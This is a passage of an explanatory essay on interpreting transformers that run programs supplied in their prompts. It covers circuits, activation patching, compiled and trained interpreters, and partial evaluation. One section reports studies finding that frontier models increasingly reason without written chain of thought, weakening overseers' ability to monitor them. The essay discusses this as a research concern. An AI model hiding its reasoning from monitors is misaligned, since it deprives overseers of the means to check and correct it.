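# Interpreting neural networks that run programs given in their context

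## Background: transformers, in-context learning and circuit analysis

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Tokens are words, parts of words and punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary, often of around 50,000 entries. Nearly all current language models are transformers, a design that dates from 2017. People steer a model with a prompt, the text it has to continue, and the prompt can set a task that never came up in training. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to explain a network's behavior by studying what happens inside it.

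A network contains two kinds of numbers, weights and activations. Training sets the weights (also called parameters), which then stay the same for every prompt. The network computes the activations as it processes a prompt, so they differ from one prompt to another. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) describes the weights as implementing algorithms that transform the activations step by step into an output. If the model learned a task in training, one can hope to find the whole algorithm in the weights, but a task given in the prompt does not change them.

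### Inside a transformer

A transformer first turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, by looking it up in an embedding matrix $W_E$. From then on there is one running vector at each token position, the residual stream. It is hundreds of numbers long in small models and can reach tens of thousands in large ones. Every layer computes something from the stream and adds the result back in. Leaving out a rescaling step called normalisation, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write layer $\ell$ as

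$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell),$$

where $h'_\ell$ is the stream just after the attention step. The final vector is therefore the original embedding plus everything that the layers have added. An unembedding matrix $W_U$ converts it into one score per vocabulary entry, the logit, and a function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total.

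The two terms in the formula represent attention layers, which move information between positions, and MLP layers, which process it within a position (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025, *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*). An MLP (multi-layer perceptron) uses only the vector at one position. It multiplies that vector by a matrix to produce a vector with many more dimensions. It then applies a simple nonlinear function to each number separately, such as replacing negative numbers with zero, and multiplies the result by a second matrix to return it to the original size.

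Attention does have that access. Each attention layer contains several heads that work in parallel, and each head has four weight matrices of its own. Write $x_t$ for the residual stream at position $t$. The head computes a query $q_t = W_Q x_t$ at the current position, and a key $k_s = W_K x_s$ and a value $v_s = W_V x_s$ at every position $s$ up to and including the current one. Then

$$A_{t,s} = \frac{\exp(q_t \cdot k_s/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_{s' \le t} \exp(q_t \cdot k_{s'}/\sqrt{d})}, \qquad \text{output}_t = W_O \sum_{s \le t} A_{t,s}\, v_s,$$

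where $d$ is the length of the query and key vectors, often 64 or 128. In words: the head scores every available position by how well its key matches the query, turns the scores into shares that add up to one, and takes the average of the values in those proportions. $W_O$ maps that average back into the residual stream. If there are three positions and the scores (after dividing by $\sqrt{d}$) are 2, 0 and 0, the shares come to about 0.79, 0.11 and 0.11. Papers often call these shares "attention weights", which is unfortunate, because they are activations and change with every prompt. "Attention pattern" is the safer name. Since the shares must sum to one, a head with nothing useful to read still reads something.

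Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, noticed that the four matrices fall into two pairs. $W_Q$ and $W_K$ matter only through the product $W_Q^\top W_K$, the QK part of the head, which determines where the head reads. $W_V$ and $W_O$ matter only through $W_O W_V$, the OV part, which determines what the head copies from there and in what form it writes the copy. One can separate the two parts by running the network on a prompt, recording all the attention patterns, and running it again with the patterns frozen at the recorded values. In a transformer that has only attention layers, the logits in the second run are a linear function of the tokens. Such a network is therefore nonlinear only because where its heads read depends on the prompt.

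An attention head can also change where a head in a later layer reads, by adding something to the residual stream that changes the later head's keys or queries. The best-known case is the induction head, which relies on an earlier head to find a previous occurrence of the current token and then copies the token that followed it.

### Learning a task from the prompt

A model learns in context when it performs a task that its prompt specifies, with no change to its weights. Gao and Gao (2026) study a simple case in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*. Their prompt is a list of up to twelve short sentences, each followed by an invented label. For example, "The soup was cold and the waiter rude" has the label *bar*, and "A gorgeous evening with old friends" has the label *foo*. The last line is a new sentence, "I would not go back to that place", with the label missing. An ordinary pretrained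 model with three or four billion weights fills in *bar*. This is called a few-shot prompt, where each labelled example is a "shot".

Training may well have taught the model to tell a complaint from a compliment, but it can't have taught the model that complaints go with *bar*, because the researchers made up that pairing. If they swap *foo* and *bar* throughout the prompt, the right answer to the last line becomes *foo*, and the model's preference switches too. Both runs use the same weights, so whatever links complaints to *bar* in the first run and to *foo* in the second must be in the activations.

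Gao and Gao measure how strongly the model favors the correct label with the margin, which is the natural logarithm of the correct label's probability minus the natural logarithm of the other label's probability. A margin of 0 nats means the model gives both labels the same probability, 1 nat means it gives the correct one about 2.7 times the probability of the other, and 2 nats means a factor of $e^2$, or about 7.4.

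Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, argue that logarithmic measures suit the transformer architecture better than probabilities. The residual stream is a sum, so a component that favours one answer adds a roughly fixed amount to the difference between two logits, which equals the difference between their log-probabilities. The effect on the probability depends on its starting value, so the same increase of 2 nats can raise it by 1 percentage point or by 40. However, a change that simply damages the model will reduce its confidence in a wrong answer towards chance, which looks like an improvement on this scale, so it is worth checking the two answers separately.

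### Circuits and the tools for finding them

Researchers can represent a network's computation as a graph, with components such as attention heads and MLP layers as nodes and the flow of information between them as edges. A circuit is a part of that graph that they hold responsible for some behaviour. To test whether the circuit is necessary, they remove it and check whether this disrupts the behaviour. To test whether it is sufficient, they give everything outside the circuit activations from an unrelated or altered prompt and check whether the behaviour persists. Barez and colleagues report that circuits seldom pass both tests while staying small, and typically account for 60 to 80 percent of the variation in the behaviour.

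The gentlest tool does not touch the network at all. A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on the activations at some layer to predict a property of the text, for example whether a sentence is a complaint. If it succeeds, the information is there. It might also succeed because the classifier is powerful enough to fit almost anything, so a careful study trains a second probe on random labels and reports how much better the first one does. Even a clean result shows only that the information is present. The network may make no use of it. To get at use, one can delete the direction $w$ that the probe found, replacing the activation $h$ with

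$$\tilde{h} = h - \frac{h \cdot w}{\lVert w \rVert^2}\, w,$$

and see whether the output changes. If it does, that is evidence of use (provided the deletion has not also removed something else). No change proves little, because the network may hold a second copy of the same information elsewhere.

Ablation is the removal of a component's contribution. A crude method sets the component's output to zero, but zero has no special meaning for most components, and a network that suddenly receives zeros may fail for reasons unrelated to the task. Mean ablation, which substitutes the component's average output over a set of prompts, is usually better. Both methods need a baseline, because almost any damage lowers performance somewhat. Gao and Gao therefore compare each set of heads that they ablate with random sets of the same size from the same layers. Six heads that they had identified as carrying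 out one step of the task turned out to matter no more than six random ones, because the model spreads that step over about twenty heads.

Ablation can also make a component look less important than it is. When researchers remove some attention heads, other heads that are normally inactive perform part of the same function. In one study that Heimersheim and Nanda cite, these replacements offset about 70 percent of the removal's effect.

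Activation patching is more precise and provides most of the causal evidence about in-context learning. It uses two prompts that differ in one respect, such as Heimersheim and Nanda's "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". The experimenter runs the model on the Louvre prompt and saves its activations, then runs it on the Colosseum prompt but overwrites one activation, such as the output of one MLP layer, with the saved value. If the answer moves from Rome towards Paris, that activation carries information about which landmark it is. Repeating this for every layer and position maps where the model carries that information. The map leaves out everything the prompts share, such as being English sentences about a location. If the second prompt were the Colosseum sentence in Italian, the procedure would locate information about the language instead.

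The direction of a patch determines what it tests. Copying an activation from a prompt that produces the behaviour into one that doesn't tests whether the activation is enough to restore the behaviour. Copying in the other direction tests whether the behaviour depends on it. Suppose a component C needs signals from both A and B. Restoring A alone has no effect because B is still wrong, so an experimenter who tried only that would wrongly conclude that A is irrelevant. Breaking A would show that C needs it. If either signal is enough for C, restoring A works, but breaking A has no visible effect because B is intact.

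In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) varied the measure of success and the method of altering the prompt in models of up to six billion weights. They found that these choices can change the conclusions drawn about the network, so a patching result is best read together with the pair of prompts and the measure used.

### Explaining activations and explaining weights

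Probing, ablation and patching all involve running the network on a chosen set of prompts and inspecting or altering its activations. The evidence therefore covers only those prompts and others like them. Heimersheim and Nanda state explicitly that patching does not support claims about behaviour outside the chosen distribution.

The alternative is to study the weight matrices, which are the same whatever the prompt. Elhage and colleagues showed that this is possible for very small models. In a transformer with a single attention layer and no MLPs, one can multiply a head's QK part by the embedding matrix on both sides to get a table of how strongly any token attends to any other. Multiplying the OV part by the embedding and unembedding matrices gives a second table, of how much attending to a given token raises the score of each possible next token. One can use these tables to predict some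 of the model's mistakes without running it. For example, a head that promotes both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" must also promote "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind", because one table determines where the head attends, the other determines what it promotes, and neither has an entry for all three words together.

The drawback is the size of the tables. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, each table has 2.5 billion entries. Elhage and colleagues compare the resulting understanding to that of a large database, which works in a known way but holds far too much to keep in one's head. Larger models are harder to understand this way because their later layers act on what earlier layers have written, and no longer on plain tokens. *Weights Read and Write Features* (Cao, Pruinelli and Thai, 2026) raises a second difficulty. A weight matrix can be split into parts in many ways, and one has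 to look at activations to determine which parts correspond to anything the network does on real text.

Explaining prompts one at a time until every prompt is covered may still leave the network unexplained. As Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) argue in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, one could make up a separate component for every prompt, each built to reproduce the network's output on that prompt and to play no part on any other. Each explanation would fit its prompt perfectly, but the collection would be a lookup table, useless for any new prompt and unrelated to how the network works. Their method, parameter decomposition, splits the weights into simple parts, only a few of which are used on any one input, and adds conditions meant to rule out such tables.

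Some methods fall between the two kinds. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) draw a detailed graph of the computation on one prompt, freezing the attention patterns to keep the graph manageable. The graph shows what information the heads moved between positions but not why they read from the positions they did, so it captures the OV side and omits the QK side. The researchers can also compute connections that hold across many prompts, but these are often harder to read because unrelated connections interfere with one another. Gao and Gao's circuit is also a mixed case, because its heads are fixed parts of the network but the evidence for what they do comes from running prompts in one format, a list of labelled sentences followed by an unlabelled one.

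For the *foo* and *bar* prompt, therefore, even a perfect reading of the weights would reveal at most the general mechanism for comparing a new sentence with earlier ones and copying the label that fits, not the rule that complaints go with *bar*.

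## Interpreters and programs inside a network

Ordinary computing has a name for a fixed mechanism that takes its rule from outside: an interpreter. The Python interpreter is a single piece of software, and it will run any Python program, including ones nobody had thought of when its developers finished it. To be exact, let $f_p(x)$ be the result of carrying out program $p$ on input $x$ by the rules of some programming language. An interpreter for that language is a fixed procedure $U$ with

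$$U(p, x) = f_p(x)$$

for every program $p$ in the language and every input $x$. If $p$ never finishes on $x$, neither does $U$. When the interpreter is a neural network, its weights fix $U$, and $p$ and $x$ both arrive in the prompt.

Suppose a language has two instructions, D for "double the number" and T for "add 3", and a program is a string of Ds and Ts that the network carries out from left to right. With the prompt "D T", the network turns 5 into 10 and then 13, while with "T D" it turns 5 into 8 and then 16. Its weights are the same in both runs. There are $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ programs of ten instructions and more than a million of twenty, but an interpreter needs only the two rules and some way of working through the string in order.

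A network could also get "D T" right by memorising the answer. The definition allows this, because a table with one row per program satisfies it over any finite set of programs. The difference between such a table and an interpreter appears only when somebody tries a program that has no row.

It is also not always possible to tell from inputs and outputs which program ran. "T D D T T" and "D T T T D" are different programs, but both compute $4x + 18$, so their outputs are the same for every $x$.

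### Explicit, inferred and selected programs

In the toy prompts, the program is explicit because its instructions are written out. A prompt could instead give only examples, such as 1 becomes 5, 2 becomes 7 and 4 becomes 11, and leave the network to work out what 5 becomes. The answer is again 13, but the prompt contains no D or T. The network has to infer something equivalent to doubling and adding 3, and whatever it infers exists only in its activations. *Towards Training Transformers as a Universal Computer* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) makes this distinction between its own model and an earlier one by Grau-Moya and colleagues. The earlier model received only the symbols that random programs printed, while the newer one receives the program's text and the current state of its execution.

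A prompt may also do much less and only select a procedure that the weights already contain. In *A CPU Inside an LLM*, Sah (2026) calculated weights for circuits that add, subtract and multiply numbers of up to six digits, and inserted them without any training into two pretrained language models, IBM's Granite 4.2 3B and Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 4B. A prompt such as "412 + 95 =" activates the addition circuit, which writes out the sum, and the model then continues its sentence. On 1,200 problems, the share of answers that began with the right number rose from 15.7 to 97.1 percent in Granite and from 47.3 to 99.5 percent in Qwen. Because the arithmetic methods are in the weights and the prompt supplies only the numbers and the sign between them, no prompt can make these circuits divide.

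Testing a network on programs unlike any in training can help show whether it interprets programs or only selects among stored ones. A network that only selects has nothing stored for the new program and will fail, while an interpreter should get it right. If training covered most strings of five instructions, another string of five is a weak test and a string of ten is a good one. When the network has to infer the program from examples, the examples should come from a function that no training task resembled. Success is more informative than failure, since an interpreter may also fail to keep track of its position in a long program.

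Some systems fit the descriptions of both an interpreter and a selector. Sah also compiled a circuit that evaluates logical expressions with three true-or-false terms, and it was right on all 1,728 test cases. The operators in the prompt determine the answer, so they look like an explicit program. But the circuit doesn't respond to a chain of four terms, so its language contains only finitely many programs. Its behavior fits both an interpreter for a very small language and a selector with many options. Even a full interpreter selects stored rules at the lowest level, such as the doubling rule for the token D, and the prompt determines how those rules are arranged.

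### Proofs that a transformer can run programs

In *Looped Transformers as Programmable Computers*, Giannou, Rajput and colleagues (2023) set by hand the weights of a transformer that runs programs given in its input. The network runs in a loop, with the output of each pass becoming the input of the next. The input is a sequence of vectors with three parts: commands (the program), memory (the data) and a scratchpad for intermediate results. Each position includes an encoding of its address, so an attention head can read a particular memory cell by matching its query to that cell's address.

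The machine has a single instruction, SUBLEQ, short for "subtract and branch if less than or equal to zero". SUBLEQ(a, b, c) subtracts the number in cell a from the number in cell b and stores the result in b. If the result is zero or negative, execution jumps to line c, and otherwise it goes on to the next line. This one instruction is enough for a universal computer. The toy program "D T", for example, takes three lines. Let cell x hold 5, z hold 0 and m hold −3, and let every jump lead to the next line, so that the jumps make no difference:

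1. Subtract x from z, which leaves −5 in z.
2. Subtract z from x, which leaves 10 in x.
3. Subtract m from x, which leaves 13 in x.

Moving the third line to the front gives "T D", and x ends at 16.

Each pass through the network executes one line of the program. The layers fetch the line that the program counter points to, copy the two numbers to the scratchpad, subtract, write the result back and update the counter. Giannou and colleagues do this with nine layers of two heads each. The number of layers depends on how much work one instruction involves, not on the length of the program. With a more flexible instruction, networks of at most thirteen layers can approximately invert matrices or train a small neural network described in the input.

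A language model works differently in one respect. It can't overwrite its input, only add tokens to the end. Qiu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Ask, and It Shall Be Given*, proved that this is no obstacle in principle. There is one transformer $\Gamma$ of finite size such that, for every computable function $\varphi$, some prompt $\pi_\varphi$ makes it compute $\varphi$:

$$\text{readout}\big(\text{generate}_\Gamma(\pi_\varphi \cdot \text{tokenize}(x))\big) = \varphi(x) \quad \text{for every input } x.$$

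Here "tokenize" turns the input into tokens, the dot joins them to the prompt, and "readout" extracts the answer from the text that $\Gamma$ generates. The transformer is chosen first, then the function, then a prompt for that function, and finally the input, so the same transformer works for every function and the same prompt works for every input to its function. This is the definition of $U(p, x)$ again, with a language that can express every computable function. Such a system is called Turing-complete, and the result is known as the Turing completeness of prompting.

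$\Gamma$ can't have memorised every computable function, because there are infinitely many of them and it has finitely many weights. The prompt is also finite, so it can't list every answer when there are infinitely many possible inputs. Tokenize and readout run in time proportional to the length of the text they handle, which is too little time to do the hard part of the computation.

For the proof, Qiu and colleagues designed a simple machine with two endless tapes of 0s and 1s and a head on each tape. Its instructions move a head one cell left or right, write a 0 or a 1, jump to another line if the current cell holds a particular digit, or halt. The prompt contains a program for this machine. The transformer has no tapes, so each token it generates records a step of the execution, and it uses this record to work out where the heads are and what the cells under them contain. The record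 is a chain of thought, the intermediate text that a model produces before its answer. The proof needs it because a fixed transformer that must answer immediately can't determine whether the number of 1s is odd for inputs of every length.

The log is reasonably short. A computation that takes $t$ steps on a Turing machine, the standard theoretical model of a computer, needs on the order of $t \log t$ steps of chain of thought. The other assumptions are less realistic:

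- Generation can continue for as long as the program runs, with no limit on the length of the text.
- Arithmetic is exact, and the number of bits it needs grows with the logarithm of input length plus running time. Going from a thousand steps to a million roughly doubles it.
- Attention is "hard", meaning that each head reads only the best-matching position, or averages over several if they tie. The softmax in ordinary models always gives the others a small share.

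A real model has a limited context window (the text it can take in at once) and computes with a fixed number of bits, so at best it can interpret programs whose execution fits within these limits. The theorem also gives no reason to expect training to produce $\Gamma$ or anything like it.

This theorem is easily confused with a related kind of result, in which the program is part of the weights. Li, Svete and colleagues (2026), in *Efficiently Representing Algorithms with Chain-of-Thought Transformers*, proved that transformers can follow textbook algorithms such as sorting at close to the algorithms' normal speed. Their simulation avoids the slowdown of going through a Turing machine, which has to move along its tape cell by cell to reach a distant entry. The construction starts from a given program and builds a transformer for it, with an MLP that encodes the program's lines. Running another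 program requires different weights, unless the first program was itself an interpreter, in which case the transformer is one too.

### Interpreters that people compiled into weights

In March 2026 the AI company Percepta put a practical programming language inside a transformer. *Can LLMs Be Computers?* (Tzamos, 2026) describes the network, which executes WebAssembly, a low-level language that C code can be translated into. It has seven layers and a residual stream of only 36 numbers, split into pairs among 18 heads. To compute 3 + 5, the program places 3 and 5 on a stack, adds them and outputs the result. The network does the addition itself, without outside software, and writes out each stage as tokens: 03, then 05, then 08, then the output and a marker that the program has halted.

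A program that reads from memory must find the value most recently stored at some index, and Percepta's heads do this with two numbers per key. A value stored at index $j$ gets the key $(2j, -j^2)$, and a head looking for index $i$ uses the query $(i, 1)$. The match between them is

$$(2j, -j^2)\cdot(i, 1) = 2ij - j^2 = i^2 - (i-j)^2,$$

which is greatest when $j = i$. If the head wants index 4, the score is 16 for index 4 and 15 for indices 3 and 5, so a head that reads only the best match gets the right cell. Other heads keep track of the position in the program and the height of the stack. They average all the past changes and multiply by the number of tokens so far, which gives the running total.

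The short keys also make the network fast. Each key is a point in a plane, and the best match for a query is the point that lies farthest in the query's direction. Geometric methods can find that point without checking all the others, so the time per lookup grows with the logarithm of the trace's length, while in ordinary attention it grows in proportion to the length. Percepta reports that the network generates more than 30,000 tokens per second on an ordinary processor, runs millions of steps correctly, and solves a famously hard Sudoku in under three minutes.

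The weights of the model Tzamos describes came from a compiler. Tzamos writes that the model "learns an interpreter", which suggests training, but the next sentence refers to "the compilation machinery we built for generating those weights". The model's speed and reliability are therefore properties of a design that people worked out in advance.

*Loom* (Turkcan, 2026) extends the looped design from one instruction to 22, using eight layers whose weights Turkcan derived analytically. A single layer does the arithmetic for every instruction, because an earlier layer prepares the two operands so that one subtraction gives the right result. Turkcan checked that subtraction on all 65,536 pairs of eight-bit numbers. The last layer returns stored values to exactly +1 or −1 so that rounding errors don't build up. In the default version, the machine's entire state, including the program, is a table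 of 155 by 1,024 numbers with room for 928 instructions. A Sudoku solver takes 284 instructions and a playable game of Snake takes 210, and both use the same weights.

Percepta's network and Loom can only run programs. Other projects compile processors into existing language models. *LM2 Compiling a Language Model into Another Model Weights* (2026) names several of these projects. QwenPU and Qwenputer put a processor into Qwen3.5-4B, and qwenGPU puts one that handles several streams of instructions at once into the smaller Qwen3.5-2B. LM2 extends the QwenPU compiler to embed a trained network's calculations in layers added to the host model, though a program outside the network still handles routing and decoding. These projects show that a processor can be added to a pretrained model, but they aren't evidence that the model had already learned one during pretraining.

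Compiled networks show that weights of modest size can hold an interpreter and that attention is well suited to fetching instructions and data. Giannou and colleagues thought it conceivable that models such as GPT-3 use similar subroutines, but they warned that their way of choosing weights "shares no similarities with how real-world language models are trained".

### An interpreter that training found

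Xu and colleagues designed MicroPy, a small Turing-complete language, and trained an ordinary transformer from random weights to execute it. The transformer has ten layers and 59.5 million weights. MicroPy has procedures, variables, a conditional, an equality test and operations that read or change the attributes of objects. It has no built-in arithmetic. A binary number is a chain of objects that represent bits, and a program adds two numbers by working along their chains.

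The model performs one small step at a time. Its prompt contains the definitions of all procedures and expressions, the current values of the variables, the changes made so far and the stack of unfinished work. Some steps retrieve an item from the prompt, such as the current value of a variable. Retrieving a variable's value is variable binding, which the model must do correctly whatever the names are. The other steps simplify an expression, for example by replacing a conditional with its first branch once the condition is found to be true. In the program foo(bar(obj1)), where both procedures return their argument unchanged, the model's first step replaces the name of the outer expression with its definition, a call to foo. A finite number of kinds of step is enough to run any program in the language.

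Keeping every step would soon fill the context window of 4,096 tokens, so software called PENCIL deletes finished work. When the text consists of earlier material $\alpha$, a subcomputation $\beta$ and its result $\gamma$, PENCIL keeps $\alpha\gamma$ and discards $\beta$. The length of the prompt then depends on how much information the program must store, not on how long it has run. PENCIL runs outside the network. The weights carry out one step of the interpreter, and ordinary code then updates the prompt and calls the network again. The networks of Giannou and colleagues and of Turkcan also run inside a loop.

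The researchers trained the network on meaningless random programs that ran for at most 128 steps. Random programs rarely reach some unusual states, such as a conditional deep inside a failed attempt at something else, so a second generator picked a target state and built an expression that would lead to it. Training took 250,000 updates, or roughly 490 billion tokens, and ran for about a week on eight GPUs.

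They then tested the model on programs that people had written for a purpose. These programs copy or flip the bits of a number, add or multiply numbers of two to ten bits, and check or find solutions to small logic puzzles with two to four variables. The model got every token right in 252 runs, which totaled about 225,000 steps. The longest run took 7,552 steps, nearly 60 times the limit in training. With an accuracy of 99.9 percent per step, a run of that length would have about one chance in 1,900 of finishing without a mistake.

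The network passes the test of unfamiliar programs, so it counts as an interpreter rather than a lookup table. Its training data included every type of operation in the test programs, but the arrangement and number of operations were new. This is a larger version of the toy case, in which a network learns D and T from short strings and then handles long ones.

The results still cover a narrow range. Xu and colleagues trained the model once, from one random starting point, so they can't say how reliably training finds such weights. The prompt format is fixed, and the vocabulary limits how many distinct object and attribute names a program can use. The test inputs are small, and no single step needed a prompt of more than about 2,200 tokens. Even with PENCIL's deletions, the model can't run a program that needs to keep more in memory than the context window can hold.

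The training data also made the task much easier. Every example showed the correct next step of an execution, in a language designed so that running a program takes only a few kinds of moves. Gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts the weights during training, can evidently find an interpreter when the data show what an interpreter does at each step. Text from the internet contains many programs and instructions but rarely a complete record of their execution, so a model trained on it may follow a written procedure in a quite different way.

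## Does knowing the weights tell you what is computed?

Suppose somebody worked out what every weight does in the network that Xu and colleagues trained to run MicroPy. They could describe how it looks up a variable and how it replaces a procedure's name with its definition. They could not say whether it is multiplying two numbers or solving a logic puzzle, because that depends on the program in the prompt. The general argument has three premises:

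1. The weights are the same for every prompt.
2. Which algorithm the network runs depends on the prompt.
3. An explanation of the weights alone mentions no prompt.

So an explanation of the weights alone cannot tell anyone which algorithm runs on a given prompt.

It is tempting to go further and conclude that weight-level interpretability, the attempt to explain a network in terms of its weights, can't reveal the computation at all. That doesn't follow. The formula $2x + 3$ mentions no particular number, yet anyone who has it can work out its value at 5. Likewise, someone who understands an interpreter and then receives a program may be able to work out what the two do together. The stronger conclusion needs a further premise:

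4. Nobody can feasibly work out the computation from the interpreter and the program together.

The claim that the weights stay the same is hard to dispute for ordinary models. Some models send each token through only a few of many blocks of weights, so the prompt affects which weights are used, but the stored numbers don't change. The third premise is close to a definition. The claims that remain open to dispute are that the algorithm depends on the prompt and that nobody can work out the result.

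### Stored procedures and levels of description

If a network only chooses among procedures that its weights already contain, a complete explanation of the weights would list each procedure and the conditions under which it runs. Sah's compiled arithmetic circuits are an example. Someone who understood those weights would know the methods for addition, subtraction and multiplication, and that a plus sign activates addition. They would need the prompt only to tell which circuit runs, because the weights contain the whole algorithm for each operation.

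A list like this is useful when it is short. Suppose a network had memorised every twenty-instruction program in the toy language of D ("double") and T ("add 3"). A table with a row for each program would explain the network completely but be nearly useless. If a network instead interprets the strings, the two rules explain it much better than a table would, though they don't specify which string it will be given.

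Whether the algorithm depends on the prompt also depends partly on how one describes it. The looped machine of Giannou and colleagues goes through the same cycle on every pass, whichever program it is running, so at that level the weights fix the algorithm completely. At the level of the program, the machine might add two numbers on one prompt and sort a list on another. Both descriptions are correct. An engineer checking whether the machine ever reads the wrong memory cell needs the lower-level description, but finding out what the machine is being used for requires the higher-level one, which the weights don't supply.

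### Specialising an interpreter to one program

When the program is explicit, one can simply read it. One can also combine it with the interpreter and simplify. Computer scientists call this partial evaluation: take a procedure with two inputs, fix one of them, and do in advance all the work that depends only on the fixed one. For an interpreter $U$ and a program $p$, the result is a procedure $U_p$ with

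$$U_p(x) = U(p, x) \quad \text{for every input } x.$$

The interpreter for the toy language starts with a value $v = x$ and looks at the next instruction. If it is D, the interpreter replaces $v$ with $2v$, and if it is T, with $v + 3$. It repeats this until there are no instructions left, then returns $v$. Now fix the program to "D T" and leave $x$ unknown:

1. The next instruction is D, so $v$ becomes $2x$.
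2. The next instruction is T, so $v$ becomes $2x + 3$.
3. No instructions are left, so the result is $2x + 3$.

The looking and the branching are finished before any input arrives, and the remaining formula contains no D, no T and no loop. The program "T D" gives $2(x + 3) = 2x + 6$ in the same way. Every program in this language reduces to the form $ax + b$. To find $a$ and $b$, one starts with $a = 1$ and $b = 0$ and goes through the instructions in order, doubling both numbers for each D and adding 3 to $b$ for each T. A program of twenty instructions takes twenty small updates, which give its result for all inputs. The claim that nobody can work out the computation is therefore false for this language.

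Yoshihiko Futamura pointed out in 1971 that specialising an interpreter to a program amounts to compiling the program. How much simpler the compiled version is depends on the language. If the program branches on the value of its input $x$, specialisation has to keep both branches, and if $x$ determines how often a loop repeats, it has to keep the loop. Specialising the SUBLEQ machine to a long program would remove the fetching and copying but leave the subtractions and jumps, which are more or less the original program. The result would still be useful because it would confirm that the network's machinery adds nothing to what is written in the prompt.

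A transformer already does part of this. If the program comes before the input, the heads at the program's positions can't read the later tokens, so the keys and values there are the same for every $x$. Software that runs language models often computes them once and stores them. The network is then a function of the input alone, with the program stored as a table of numbers. This is a correct partial evaluation, but it explains nothing because nothing has been simplified. The toy interpreter became simple because its tests had yes-or-no answers, so whole branches could be removed. A softmax head gives every position a share that depends on $x$, so hardly anything can be removed without changing the result. Rewriting the prompt's effect as a change to the weights is another form of specialisation, and it can also produce numbers that nobody can interpret.

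So the fourth premise depends on how cleanly the weights implement the interpreter and on whether anyone has found out how they do it. The designers of a compiled interpreter know which numbers hold the program counter and which hold the data, but for a trained network someone has to discover this.

A more basic difficulty with reading the program off the prompt is that the prompt only shows what the network ought to do. A language model might misread an instruction, or recognise code that looks familiar and produce a remembered answer without following the code. Studying the network itself can show whether it carries out the instructions.

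### Programs with no text to read

Partial evaluation needs a program to start from, and a program inferred from examples isn't written anywhere. Suppose the examples are 1 becomes 5, 2 becomes 7 and 4 becomes 11. The rule $2x + 3$ fits them and turns 5 into 13. The rule $2x + 3 + (x-1)(x-2)(x-4)$ also fits them, because the extra term is zero at 1, 2 and 4, but it turns 5 into 25. The prompt is consistent with both rules, and the weights determine which one a network is more likely to use, so two networks could read the same prompt and run different programs. Knowing the weights therefore matters more for inferred programs than for explicit ones.

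Researchers can treat the examples as the program and the network's method of inference as the interpreter. Suppose they found that the weights fit a straight line to the examples. They could do the fit on paper, get a slope of 2 and an intercept of 3, and know the inferred program without looking at the activations. If nobody has worked out the method, or it is too complicated to carry out separately, they have to recover the inferred program from the activations by probing and patching.

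A chain of thought helps somewhat, because people can check the working that a model writes out. But frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning, according to *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests these models before their release. In AISI's tests on mathematics problems, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra used no written working to solve problems that would take a strong contest student about 40 minutes. For the earlier models that AISI tested, the limit was about 6 minutes, as reported in 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news article about the study. Both times are estimates of how hard the problems are for people, not how long the model took. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the technical report on the same tests, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) write that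 some of the properties that make models easy to oversee are weakening faster than they had expected.

The trend will probably continue, because models get better at reasoning without written steps as they improve in general. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reports that a model reasons better this way when its base model (the version that has only learned to predict text) predicts text better, and that some architecture changes also help.

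These results concern where the reasoning takes place and don't reveal where the algorithm came from. A model that solves a contest problem without writing out its reasoning may be applying a method that training stored in its weights, where someone could in principle find it. Or it may put together a new procedure for the problem, which would exist only in the activations. Either way, there is no written record to compare with an explanation, so a mistaken explanation is harder to catch.

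### Understood parts and the systems they form

A researcher with a full account of the interpreter and a full copy of the program might still not understand the two together. A programmer can know how a transistor works, how to wire transistors into a processor and a memory, how to write a Python compiler, and how to code and train a neural network in Python, and still have no idea what the trained network is doing. So it seems that a system made of understandable parts, connected in an understandable way, need not be understandable itself. If so, researchers could divide a network into ten thousand small circuits, explain every one, and still not understand the network. Using smaller circuits would make each one easier to explain, but researchers would have more explanations to combine.

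However, the argument is only that understandable parts need not form an understandable system, which is weaker than saying they cannot. Engineers regularly build understandable systems from understandable parts by deliberately giving the parts clean interfaces. Someone reading a Python program doesn't have to think about transistors, because the language hides them. On this view, combining explanations is a large engineering job, and the argument shows only that it won't happen by itself. Sceptics reply that people understand large software systems only in outline, well short of what a guarantee of safety would require.

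The example of the programmer may also prove less than it appears to. People wrote every layer of that stack up to and including the training script, but training produced the weights, and what we don't understand begins with them. So the example doesn't clearly show that we can understand every part of a system without understanding the whole. It shows this only if we count each multiplication inside the network as a part we understand, which is a limited kind of understanding.

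In a network that interprets programs, the language the programs are written in is the interface between them and the weights. If the weights implement that language cleanly, researchers can verify the interpreter once and after that only need to read the programs. If they don't, for example because the effect of an instruction varies with the words around it, researchers have to study every program together with the weights.

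### Neuroscience methods on a microprocessor

Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, tested whether common neuroscience techniques could recover the known computation of a real interpreter, the MOS 6502 processor used in the Apple I and the Commodore 64. Others had photographed the chip, reconstructed its complete wiring, including 3,510 switching transistors, and built a simulator accurate enough to run old video games. Jonas and Kording used three of these games, *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*. The wiring corresponds to a network's weights, the voltages to its activations, and the games to the programs it runs.

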